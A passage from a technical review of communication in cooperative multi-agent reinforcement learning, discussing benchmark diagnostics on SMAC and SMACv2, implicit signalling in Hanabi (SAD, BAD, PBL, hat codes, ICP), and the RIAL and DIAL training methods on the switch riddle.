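A channel can therefore add at most 14.8, less than the 24 estimated from the full-state comparison. A large gap between a silent team and a full-state team may mean that the agents need better sensors rather than a channel. A small gap is more informative if the full-state team trained well, because sharing observations cannot help more than seeing the full state.

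### StarCraft battles without observations

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 battles against the game's built-in opponent. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a fixed distance. To test how much the agents needed even their own observations, Ellis and colleagues trained normal policies alongside open-loop policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. Both had access to the full state during training, as is usual with centralised training.

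They used two standard algorithms. MAPPO improves the agents' policies directly, using a value estimate based on the full state. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. With MAPPO, the open-loop policies matched the normal ones on several maps, including one on which three stalkers and five zealots fight an identical army. On others they did much worse than the normal ones but still won often. QMIX also found good open-loop policies on some maps where MAPPO's had failed or done worse than the normal ones. There were only four maps on which neither algorithm learned a good open-loop policy: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

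A second experiment measured how well the time step alone predicts the team value that QMIX has learned. When every feature of the state and observations was masked, the prediction error was about 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

Phan and colleagues attribute this to SMAC's lack of observation noise and to its battles starting from nearly the same position each time. They plotted the agents' joint observations from the first five steps of 1,000 battles. The starting observations were very similar across battles, and the time step alone was enough to distinguish them from later ones. An agent can therefore use the time step to predict roughly what it will observe.

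Where an open-loop team wins as often as a normal one, agents gain nothing measurable from their own observations, and there is little reason to expect them to gain from their teammates'. The four maps where the open-loop policies failed require agents to use their observations, but may not require agents to share them. Units in SMAC can see farther than they can shoot, and the armies start close together, so a team can do without communication by moving into range and attacking any enemy it sees.

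### SMACv2 and its extended partial observability mode

Ellis and colleagues redesigned the benchmark as SMACv2 so that fixed plans would fail. At the start of each battle, the program randomly chooses the unit types in each army and places the units at random, either on opposite sides of the map or with the agents surrounded. Each unit type also has its true sight and attack ranges from the game, with a minimum attack range, instead of one fixed value for all types. The open-loop policy could not learn to play well on any of the new maps. In the masking experiment, hiding all features also raised the prediction error more on SMACv2, by at least 12% of the average value on every map tested, compared with at most 7% on the original maps.

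These changes add randomness, but they do not ensure that one agent knows something another needs. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an extended partial observability mode. The first agent to see an enemy sees it normally. Every other agent gets one random draw for that enemy, which succeeds with probability *p*. If the draw fails, the agent can't see the enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. The recommended setting is *p* = 0, so only the first agent to see an enemy can ever see it.

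At first, teams did about as well at *p* = 0 as at *p* = 1 because of a side channel. SMAC gives each agent a list of its currently available actions, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is within range. An agent could therefore learn from the list that a target was nearby without seeing it. Ellis and colleagues removed the list and made impossible attacks do nothing. They also changed the battles to six agents against five enemies, because in even battles more basic problems seemed to keep the choice of target from mattering.

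After these changes, teams with *p* = 1 came close to solving some of the maps, while teams with *p* = 0 struggled to win even a modest share of games. Setting *p* to 0.5 helped little. This is the best evidence from the StarCraft family that hidden information can hurt performance. The comparison is not quite a test of silence against full sharing, because agents at *p* = 1 still see only enemies within their own sight range.

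### Full information on SMACv2

In the standard mode of SMACv2, more information appears to matter much less. Li and colleagues trained a version of MAPPO whose agents received the full state during the battle as well as in training. These agents did about as well as agents with partial observations, and the researchers concluded that global information is not important for learning on SMACv2. This result is specific to the benchmark, since the same study found that partial observability was a critical obstacle for simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents.

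This result supports the conclusion that teams trained with MAPPO could not use full information to win more battles. If both teams had been close to their best, it would also imply that messages help very little, because a full-state team has at least as much information as a full-sharing one. But they were probably not close to their best, since the partially informed version of MAPPO won between 29% and 51% of battles, depending on the map, and AgentMixer won more on every map with no more information. Adding a channel to a team trained with MAPPO would probably not bring a large improvement on the standard maps, and a failure to improve there would be poor evidence against the channel.

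Researchers can study communication on maps designed for it. In addition to SMACv2, *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four battles from SMAC-Comm, a communication-intensive variant of SMAC.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

The StarCraft results raised the question of whether other benchmarks had similar weaknesses. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites. They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, a similar algorithm in which each agent learns its own value estimate from its own observations. They ran each algorithm with a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, and with a feed-forward network, which reacts only to the current observation, using ten seeds for each.

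Their first measure is the memory gap, the return of the recurrent team minus that of the feed-forward team:

Δ = J(π_recurrent) − J(π_feed-forward).

They compared runs with the same seed and counted a scenario as benefiting from memory if the gap was reliably above zero in a statistical test and the agents' actions depended on their memory. Only 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%) met both criteria. The recurrent agents' actions depended on history to some extent in all 37, so agents often used memory without earning more from it.

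The second measure, private information flow, is closer to the question of communication. It asks how much agent *i*'s history reveals about agent *j*'s action beyond what *j*'s own history reveals:

PIF(*i* → *j*) = I(*h*ᵢ ; *a*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ).

Here I is conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about *a*ⱼ from learning *h*ᵢ when *h*ⱼ is already known. The audit divides it by the uncertainty about *a*ⱼ that remains given *h*ⱼ, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The audit also calculates it after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, to allow for estimation errors from limited data. A scenario passes if the original estimate exceeds the shuffled one for any agent under any of the training methods.

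| Suite | Memory helps | Private information flow detected |
|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds (simple moving agents) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps (a faster version of SMAC) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robots with one agent per group of joints) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked (a cooking game) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
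| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

Tessera and colleagues regard the results from two versions of Overcooked as support for their measure. The first version hides nothing, and the second deliberately hides information from some players. The detection rate did not change, however, between the original and SMACv2-style maps.

The memory gap has the same weakness as the full-sharing test. A recurrent network can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is never worse than the best feed-forward one. Yet the median gap was negative in 14 scenarios, which means memory made learning harder. In Hanabi, where players see their partners' cards but not their own and must interpret hints, the gap was small and not significant. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms failing to use memory well in that game.

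A deeper problem with using private information flow to measure the need for communication is that its exact value is zero for every team in a Dec-POMDP. Each agent acts only on its own history, so once that history is known exactly, a teammate's history cannot improve the prediction of the agent's action. Positive estimates must therefore come from approximations in the calculation. Shuffling does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history.

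In the scout and driver example, private information flow is zero whether the channel is closed or in use. With the channel closed, the driver's choice doesn't depend on what the scout sees, even though a two-bit channel would be worth 3/4. With the channel open and in use, the driver's history already contains the message. A better measure of need would concern the action the driver *should* take. The scout's observation contains two bits of information about the correct sector, and the driver's history without messages contains none.

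### Three particle-world tasks

The particle worlds were the only suite in which every scenario passed all of the audit's criteria. Tessera and colleagues examined three tasks more closely, using MAPPO:

| Task | What is hidden | Channel | Memory gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | Each agent sees the other's goal | Wide (size 10) | 6.50 |
| Speaker–Listener | Only the speaker, which cannot move, sees the listener's goal | Narrow (size 3) | 14.84 |
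| Simple Spread | Agents must cover different landmarks without knowing one another's plans | None | 2.50 |

The audit's other measures differ across these tasks. Directed action information measures how much one agent's past reveals about a second agent's current action, given only the second agent's past. It does not condition on the second agent's current observation, so a message that has just arrived counts as influence. It was highest in Speaker–Listener, where the listener can learn its goal only from the speaker. In Simple Reference, directed action information and private information flow were both low, and the agents relied least on history. Tessera and colleagues explain that the wide channel makes the goal available again at every step, so agents can react to the latest message.

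Private information flow was highest in Simple Spread, which has no communication channel. Agents there coordinate through their movements, and the measure responds to the resulting links between their histories and actions. Ranking the three tasks by this measure would put Simple Spread first and understate the need for communication in Simple Reference, where each agent depends on its partner to learn its own goal. To find out how much the channels help, a designer would have to remove them and retrain the teams.

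### Conventions that ignore observations

Agents that train together can also remove the need for information by making themselves predictable. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the Prediction Game. At each step, four agents see the previous actions of their two neighbours, choose an action, and predict what the others will choose. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. The game appears to require agents to model their partners carefully.

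Recurrent agents scored 9.97 and feed-forward agents 9.59. Blind agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 with recurrent networks and 9.23 with feed-forward networks. The agents had settled on fixed patterns of action that their partners could learn during training. Even agents that received observations made little use of them. When scripted agents replaced two of the four, the scores of every kind of team dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8.

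The researchers then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting at a random point in each episode. The agents could not predict these partners' actions with a fixed convention. Recurrent agents learned to work out the cycle from their observations, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same networks could therefore use observations when the task required it.

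Messages can add almost nothing in the original Prediction Game if the team will always play together. If some partners may be unfamiliar, information about them may well be valuable in the same game. The silent team in the test should therefore train and play with the kinds of partner that the finished team will meet. Tasks other than invented games can also leave little for messages to add. In some of the MaBrax robot tasks, blind agents without even a clock earned substantial returns.

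### Trained policies and the tasks themselves

All these diagnostics are limited because they describe the policies a particular algorithm learned. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge this about their audit and say that stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results for the same scenario. The 43% figure is therefore not the share of scenarios that require memory.

The objection does not apply equally to every result. A silent team that earns a high return proves that such a team exists, whatever algorithm found it. If the highest possible return is R_max and a silent team earns J₀, then

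value of communication ≤ R_max − J₀.

If a team wins 95% of its battles without communicating, any communication channel can raise the win rate by at most five percentage points. This limit is a property of the task, and its only uncertainty is the error in measuring the win rate. The open-loop results on the easier SMAC maps and the blind agents' scores in the Prediction Game set the same kind of limit.

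Failures prove much less, because the algorithm may be at fault when a silent team does badly or when a fully informed team does no better. Showing that a task needs communication requires showing that no silent team can do well. A short argument is enough for the driver, and an exact solver can find the best silent team for the tiger task. Neither is usually possible in a large benchmark, where the most a designer can do is try hard to improve the silent team before attributing a communicating team's advantage to the channel.

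## Communicating through actions, without a channel

The silence baseline includes whatever agents learn from one another's actions, so before adding a channel, a designer should ask how much information those actions can already convey.

### What partners learn from an action

Suppose the scout has its own car, which the driver can see. When the scout sets off north, the driver may learn something in two ways. The scout's headlights might light up a road sign, which would help the driver even if the scout had picked its direction at random. The driver can also infer that the target is probably in the north, because the scout chose to go there when it could have gone elsewhere. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and points out that the choice conveys nothing to a receiver who cannot interpret it.

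Bayes' rule shows how much the driver can infer from the choice. If the scout takes action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*) when the target is in sector *s*, then on seeing *a* the driver should believe

P(*s* | *a*) = π(*a* | *s*) P(*s*) / Σₛ′ π(*a* | *s*′) P(*s*′).

When the driver sees the scout take action *a*, it learns the sector if the scout takes *a* for only one sector, but learns nothing about the sector if the scout takes *a* equally often for every sector.

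The card game Hanabi is a popular test of this kind of inference. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Every correctly played card scores a point, so the maximum is 25. Three mistaken plays end the game with a score of zero.

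Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify the colour and rank of every card it needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than it literally reveals. For example, a player who learns only that one of her cards is red can infer that it is playable, since her partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

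In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure how much players gain from such inferences. For each card played, they calculate the probability of a mistake given only the literal hints and the visible cards. They then average these probabilities and subtract the actual mistake rate. The gap was 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to take past actions literally and 21.68 points for agents at the fifth level of a training scheme in which each level learns to interpret the play of the level before. For people on a website whose players publish and teach conventions, it was 26.16 points.

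The fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the people 18.52, so the gap does not measure skill. Much of the gap came from people's use of hints that pointed to one card and prompted the partner to play another, which the agents hardly used. Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the fifth-level agents from making certain kinds of informed play. Blocking one kind lowered their score only slightly, partly because the agents made similar inferences in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77.

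### Where implicit communication ends

Explicit communication affects only what the receivers know. An agent's choice among several actions fits this definition if it would not change the team's return without a partner observing it, because such a choice can matter only as a message.

In the switch riddle, a well-known training experiment, agents visit a room one at a time, and each can leave a lamp on or off. The switch's position matters only because later visitors can see the lamp, so the switch is an explicit one-bit channel, even though it is a physical object whose position is part of the state. If the same switch also started a pump that the team needed, flipping it would be implicit communication.

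In Hanabi, giving a hint uses up a turn and a token, so deciding to hint affects the task. But every hint uses the same amount, so the choice of *which* hint to give changes only what the partners know. Choosing a hint therefore works like sending a message over an explicit channel that uses up a turn and a token each time. Bard and colleagues make a different distinction, calling a hint's literal content explicit and anything partners infer from the choice of hint implicit.

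When two robots carry a table and one pulls it to the left, the pull both moves the table and informs the other robot, so it is implicit communication. Part of its effect is physical rather than communicative, because the table would drag the other robot along even if that robot ignored the pull. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (2025) analyses a related case, in which a controller makes small changes to its control inputs while controlling the system, and a receiver that observes the system's state decodes a message from them.

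**A trace left in the environment** can inform partners who arrive later. The communication is implicit if the trace is a by-product of another activity, as footprints are of walking, and explicit if the trace has no other purpose, like a chalk mark on a wall. Wittner notes that agents have to learn to distinguish deliberate signals from the ordinary effects of other agents' work, which is difficult when traces are ambiguous.

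### What a signal costs

When an action also serves the task, the most informative action may not be the most useful one. Suppose the scout has a delivery to make and can take any of four roads. Two are equally short, and taking either of the other two reduces the team's reward by *d*. The driver sees which road the scout takes, and the team earns a reward of 1 if the driver then goes to the right sector.

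- **Using only the short roads**, the scout can convey one bit. The driver succeeds half the time, so the team earns 0.5.
- **Using one road for each sector**, the scout can convey two bits. The driver always succeeds, but the scout takes a slow road half the time, so the team earns 1 − 0.5*d*.

The four-road code is better if *d* is below 1. With a free two-bit channel, the scout could always take a short road and the team would earn 1. The channel is therefore worth 0.5*d* when *d* is below 1, and 0.5 otherwise. It is worth nothing if all four roads are equally good.

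The scout can send the first bit without losing reward because it has no reason to prefer one short road to the other. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (2026) studies how agents that already choose at random can send messages without changing the probability of any action in any state. For example, suppose the scout and the driver share the result of a coin toss in advance. To send a 0, the scout takes the left road after heads and the right road after tails, and to send a 1 it does the reverse. The scout takes each road half the time whichever bit it sends, but the driver can decode the bit from the road and the toss. An agent with only one good action cannot use this method without sometimes taking a worse action.

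### Why informative actions are hard to learn

Learning agents must try random actions to find out which ones work, but random actions don't reveal what an agent has observed. Suppose the scout intends to drive to the target's sector, but with probability ε it picks one of the four sectors at random instead. By Bayes' rule, the driver should assign probability 1 − 0.75ε to the target being in the sector the scout drove to. This is 0.925 when ε is 0.1 and 0.625 when ε is 0.5. If the driver learns to rely less on the scout's movements, the scout has less incentive to make them informative.

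*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) removes this noise with a method called SAD. During training, an agent still takes random actions, but its teammates also receive the action it currently rates highest as an input. After training, the agent always takes its highest-rated action, so its teammates only need to observe what it does.

The first test of SAD was a small game for two players, each holding one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, and the second sees that action before responding. The players can earn 8 points every time by ignoring their cards, or 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5 over 100 runs, and adding SAD's extra input raised this to 9.97.

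The improvement in Hanabi was smaller. SAD raised the average score over 13 training runs from 23.03 to 23.27 with four players and from 21.18 to 22.06 with five, but did not raise it with three.

An earlier method makes the inference explicit. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proceed as follows at each turn:

1. All agents compute the same public belief, which gives the probability of each hidden card using only information that everyone has.
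2. A shared network uses this belief to choose a complete rule for the acting agent, specifying an action for every set of cards that agent might see. The network explores by choosing different rules, and a shared random seed ensures that all agents know which one it chose.
3. The acting agent applies the rule to the cards it actually sees.
4. The others rule out every set of cards for which the rule would have given a different action.

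The agents can therefore explore without making their actions ambiguous. In two-player Hanabi, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) averaged 24.17 points when teams kept their points after a third mistake, and 23.92 when they lost them. About 40% of the information its agents had about their own cards came from conventions. In one convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant "play your newest card", and the partner did so more than 80% of the time. The agents also sometimes gave up one of the team's three lives to inform their partner, by playing a card they knew would fail.

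A high score may not require the explicit calculation. The best of Hu and Foerster's ordinary recurrent Q-learners scored 23.97 with two players under the stricter rule, slightly above BAD, although BAD had trained under the more lenient rule.

### Rewarding agents for being understood

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, give agents an extra reward for informing their partners. In their method, Policy Belief Learning (PBL), each agent has a belief module and a policy module. The belief module estimates the partner's private information from the partner's actions and other public events. The policy module chooses an action using that estimate and the agent's own observation. Training has five steps:

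1. Train an initial policy that ignores the partner.
2. Have the agents play together, and record each one's private information along with the actions its partner saw.
3. Train the belief module to predict the private information from those actions.
4. Keep the belief module fixed and improve the policy, using the task reward plus a bonus for informing the partner.
5. Return to step 2, because the new policy may give the actions different meanings.

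Let *x* be the acting agent's private information and *b*(*x*) the probability that its partner assigns to it. The bonus and the total reward are

*r*_bonus = log *b*_new(*x*) − log *b*_best(*x*),  *r* = *r*_task + α *r*_bonus.

Here *b*_new is the partner's belief after the action, *b*_best is the partner's most accurate earlier belief, and α is the bonus's weight. If the scout's first move raises the driver's probability for the right sector from 1/4 to 1/2, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. The scout cannot collect the bonus repeatedly by confusing the driver and then correcting the mistake, because the formula compares each new belief with the best one so far. But the bonus rewards sharing any private information, including facts the partner doesn't need, so setting α too high could distract agents from the task.

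PBL did about as well as BAD on the small card game. Its larger test was bidding in bridge, with opponents who always passed. Two partners, each seeing only their own 13 cards, bid in turn to agree on a contract, which states how many tricks they must win and which suit, if any, is trumps. Each bid can inform the partner, but it also rules out all lower contracts, so a bid made to share information can rule out the pair's best contract.

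Tian and colleagues tested the bidders on 30,000 deals and averaged their scores, measured as fractions of the largest possible score, over six training runs. Agents trained without the bonus learned faster at first, but PBL eventually overtook them. PBL also did better than a version that trained its belief module only once, which supports the repeated updates in step 5. Training began from a network that averaged 0.038. Agents that could remember only the latest bid reached 0.065, less than those that remembered all the bids.

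In a third experiment, Silent Guide, one agent knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and another must go there. With the bonus, the guide learned to approach the goal and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and moved to the middle of the three landmarks. The reward depends only on the listener's distance from the goal, so unless the agents can block each other, the guide's movements serve only as messages. By the test above, that makes them an explicit channel. The listener also didn't have to learn to interpret movements from scratch, because the belief modules had already learned to predict the goals of simpler agents from how those agents moved.

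### The hat code

When several partners need different information, one action can sometimes inform them all. Suppose each player *i* has a number *x*ᵢ between 0 and *k* − 1 and sees every number except their own. Player 1 adds up all the numbers they see and takes the remainder after division by *k*:

*m* = (*x*₂ + *x*₃ + … + *x*ₙ) mod *k*.

The players have agreed in advance on *k* actions numbered from 0 to *k* − 1, and player 1 takes action *m*. Every other player sees all the numbers in the sum except their own, so they can subtract the rest to recover it:

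*x*ᵢ = (*m* − the sum of the other numbers in player 1's total) mod *k*.

For example, let *k* be 8, and let players 2, 3 and 4 have 5, 7 and 2. The sum is 14, which is 6 modulo 8, so player 1 takes action 6. Player 2 sees 7 and 2 and calculates 6 − 9 = −3, which is 5 modulo 8. Player 3 calculates 6 − 7 = −1, which is 7, and player 4 calculates 6 − 12 = −6, which is 2. A single choice among eight actions carries three bits, yet each of the three players learns a different three-bit number from it. The parity plan in the prisoners' riddle is the same code with *k* = 2.

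The code works because the listeners already know most of the numbers in the sum. A player who cannot see one of the other numbers cannot decode their own, and a player who misreads one gets a wrong answer without warning. With only two players, the signal informs one listener, so the code has no advantage over signaling that player's number directly. Player 1 learns nothing about their own number and must wait for someone else to signal.

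HatBot, a hand-written program for five-player Hanabi, uses the code to give advice. Each player holds four cards and can play or discard any one of them, so there are eight possible pieces of advice. The hinting player also has eight options, because they choose one of four partners and name either a colour or a rank. One hint can therefore give each of the four partners separate advice. Bard and colleagues report that a related program, WTFWThat, which did not learn from experience, averaged 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 points with three, four and five players, but only 19.45 with two.

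### The Implicit Channel Protocol

Wang and colleagues' method, the Implicit Channel Protocol (ICP), turns part of an agent's action set into a channel. The designers first identify scouting actions, which provide information and either have no effect on the task or all have the same effect, as Hanabi hints do. At each step, an agent decides whether to take an ordinary action or send a message. A fixed map converts each message into a scouting action, and the other agents reverse the map to recover the message.

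Designers can set up the map in two ways. With a **random map**, they pair each message with a scouting action before training, and the agents learn which message to send in each situation. With a **delayed map**, the agents first train with a direct channel. The designers then assign the learned messages to scouting actions, either one to one or through the hat code, and train the agents further without the channel.

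Wang and colleagues tested the random map on a game called Guessing Numbers. Each of three agents sees the other two agents' digits and must guess its own. On each turn, an agent either guesses or reveals whether one segment of another agent's digit is lit on a seven-segment display. Agents using ICP finished in 8.63 steps on average, compared with about 12.4 for agents trained without it. Three of those steps are guesses, so ICP cut the average number of hints from about 9.4 to 5.6. A hat code written by hand would need only two hints, because each agent has 14 possible hints, enough to encode the sum modulo 10 of the digits it sees. One agent's hint could tell the other two their digits, and a hint from one of them could then tell the first agent its own.

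In a second game, four agents on a five-by-five grid searched for goals that only their teammates could see. Agents using ICP with a random map scored 2.17 times as much as the same baselines. The game suits the method because every agent can broadcast information by choosing which neighbouring square to reveal.

### How much of the Hanabi score was learned?

ICP's best-known result is an average score of 24.91 out of 25 in four-player Hanabi, with a perfect score in 91% of games. Wang and colleagues compare this with 23.81 for SAD, the best learning method they cite. Both averages come from the best of several training runs, and SAD averaged 23.27 across 13 runs.

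The designers, not the agents, supplied the hat code behind this score. They also chose hints as the scouting actions, and of the versions they trained, the one with the hat code did best. The messages came from a policy that could see every card, including the player's own. The training program grouped situations according to this policy and assigned a message to each group. Learning therefore helped determine what each partner should be told and how to act on it, but the protocol is not emergent in the sense used here, because learning did not produce the method of combining several messages into one hint.

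WTFWThat, which uses the code without any learning, gives an idea of how much the code itself contributes. With four players, it scored 24.83 and got a perfect score in 87.2% of games. It beat SAD by 1.02 points, compared with 1.10 for ICP. WTFWThat and ICP use the code differently, so this is not an exact breakdown, but it shows that most of ICP's advantage was available without learning.

*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports even higher scores for the hat-coded program when it also searches ahead before choosing an action.

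| Team | Hint code | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | Learned | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| SAD, best run | Learned | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| ICP with hat code | Supplied | – | – | 24.91 | – |
| WTFWThat | Supplied | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| WTFWThat, with search | Supplied | – | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

Even without search, WTFWThat beats SAD's best run by 0.27 points with three players, 1.02 with four and 1.88 with five, where a single hint can inform four partners. With two players, its hint code has no advantage, and the learned agents score much higher.

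*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a more recent system that trains from scratch without being given a code for hints. It learns by playing against itself or with copies of itself, depending on the game. Before each move, it also samples possible hidden cards and simulates how the game might continue. Sokota and colleagues report that it set a new state of the art in Hanabi for every team size from two to five players.

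### Choosing actions or a channel

Communicating through actions needs no extra equipment or bandwidth, and it works where rules or interference prevent messages. But partners must be able to see the actions. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) criticises ICP for assuming that every agent sees all the others' actions perfectly and immediately, which is often untrue for robots. For example, a robot behind a wall could not see its partners' actions, though it could still receive a radio message.

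The task must also offer suitable actions. Hanabi is unusually convenient because every hint uses the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues leave open how to find good signals in tasks without scouting actions, where each possible signal would also change the environment. Wittner reports that implicit methods often perform worse than explicit ones for this reason. Agents that learn their own signals may also be unable to work with partners they did not train with. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), the training setting with the best self-play scores in Hanabi had very low cross-play scores.

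Before training, a designer can estimate how much reward agents would lose by signalling through their actions. This involves listing the actions that partners can see and comparing the reward each would earn in a typical situation. If several actions are almost equally good, the agents can convey information by choosing among them, and a channel may add little. If one action is clearly best, the agents lose reward whenever they choose another, so even a narrow channel may be worthwhile.

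## Training an agent to send messages

If ordinary actions carry too little information, a designer can add a communication channel and train the agents to use it. Training the receiver is fairly routine, because a message is one more input and the reward measures how well each response worked. The sender is harder to train, because its message affects the reward only through what the receiver does.

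In 2016, Foerster and colleagues introduced two ways to train senders. Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more action and credits it with the reward the team later receives. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) uses a central trainer that holds the sender's and receiver's networks. The trainer calculates how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error, then adjusts the sender to reduce that error.

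### RIAL: a message as one more action

Both methods use deep Q-learning. A network estimates each action's Q-value, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a probability of 0.05 in these experiments, it picks one at random. The training program then moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the sum of the reward that followed and the estimated value of the next situation.

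An agent that acts and sends a message at the same step has to choose one of |U| actions and one of |M| messages. A single list with a value for every pair would need |U| × |M| entries. RIAL uses separate lists, Q_u for actions and Q_m for messages, and takes the best entry from each, so it needs only |U| + |M| entries. For ten actions and 16 messages, that means 26 outputs instead of 160, but the value of a message can't depend on which action the agent takes with it.

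Foerster and colleagues also found it essential to give each agent its own previous action and message as inputs and to disable experience replay, the usual practice of training on stored runs. An agent's partners change their behavior during training, so old runs no longer reflect how those partners act.

Suppose the target is in sector 3, every estimate is 0.25, and the program moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the message and the drive as a single step. The scout sends message 2, the driver goes to sector 1, and the team earns 0. The scout's estimate for "message 2 when the target is in sector 3" falls to 0.225, and so does the driver's estimate for "sector 1 after message 2". If the driver had chosen sector 3, both would have risen to 0.325.

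The scout's update would have been the same if the driver had gone to sector 2 or sector 4. The update indicates that the message failed but not what would have worked better.

### DIAL: passing the receiver's error back

DIAL replaces the channel during training with a direct connection between the two networks:

1. The scout's network outputs a real number *m* for each bit of the message.
2. A noisy unit converts it to *m̂* = Logistic(N(*m*, σ)). It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1.
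3. The driver's network receives *m̂*, estimates a value for each sector and chooses one.
4. The program calculates the driver's squared error and traces it backwards, by the chain rule, through the driver's network and the noisy unit into the scout's network.

After training, the unit simply outputs 1 if *m* is above zero and 0 otherwise, so only bits cross the channel.

Take the same failed run and follow one of the two bits. Let *m* be 0 and the noise happen to be 0, so *m̂* is 0.5. The driver values sector 1 at 0.4, goes there and earns 0. Suppose that raising *m̂* slightly would raise this value at a rate of 0.5. Then

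∂(error²)/∂*m* = 2(Q − *r*) × ∂Q/∂*m̂* × ∂*m̂*/∂*m* = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1,

where 0.25 is the slope of the logistic function at its midpoint. The result is positive, so the program adjusts the scout to output a slightly lower *m* when the target is in sector 3. That lowers the driver's estimate for sector 1 the next time. Under RIAL, the same failure only made message 2 less attractive. Here it also shows which way to change the message.

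With DIAL, the driver still has to try different sectors, because each error concerns only its estimate for the sector it chose. If the driver's estimates did not respond to the message at all, the middle factor would be zero and the scout would learn nothing. But networks with random parameters nearly always respond a little, which is enough for learning to start.

In longer tasks, gradients also pass back through the messages the receiver sends later, so a message can get credit for effects several steps on. DIAL also needs only one output per bit, while RIAL needs one per possible message, so an eight-bit channel takes 8 outputs in DIAL and 256 in RIAL.

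### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues first tested both methods on the switch riddle. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a lamp. The prisoner sees whether the lamp is on, can leave it on or off, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for none. The game was limited to six days with three prisoners and ten with four. Their earlier riddles paper treated setting the switch as an ordinary action, but here it became a one-bit message to the next visitor.

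With unlimited time, a simple plan always works. The prisoners appoint a counter, who alone may turn the lamp off, and each of the others turns it on exactly once. When the counter has turned it off *n* − 1 times, everyone has visited.

Finding a good plan by search is another matter. On each day a prisoner observes one of three things (still in the cell, lamp on, lamp off), so there are 3ᵗ possible histories by day *t*. For each history there are four options, since the prisoner can announce or not and leave the lamp on or off. For *n* prisoners and *T* days, the number of joint policies is

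4^(*n*(3^(*T*+1) − 3)/2).

For three prisoners, the formula gives 262,144 policies for one day, about 4.7 × 10²¹ for two, and a number with nearly 2,000 digits for the full six. It overcounts, because prisoners in their cells have nothing to decide, but removing those cases would still leave too many policies to search.

With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing, and did far better than a team that did not communicate. DIAL with parameter sharing was the fastest. In its protocol, anyone who visits after the second day can tell from the lamp whether one or two prisoners have been there before. Two signals are enough because the third prisoner to visit ends the game.

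With four prisoners, DIAL with parameter sharing did best. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing, and RIAL without sharing did no better than the team that did not communicate. When agents share parameters, every prisoner's experience trains the same communication protocol, whereas separate networks must each learn it on their own.

### Rewards that average to zero

The next two games used images of handwritten digits. In one, each of two agents sees a digit and must name its partner's digit at the fifth step. They exchange one bit per step, and four bits arrive in time, enough for 16 messages. DIAL with parameter sharing learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In the other game, the digits are also red or green, and each agent can send a single bit. The agents can use the bit to send the colour or whether the digit is odd or even,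 and sending odd or even earns twice the reward. DIAL again reached the best protocol, while RIAL fluctuated among poorer ones.

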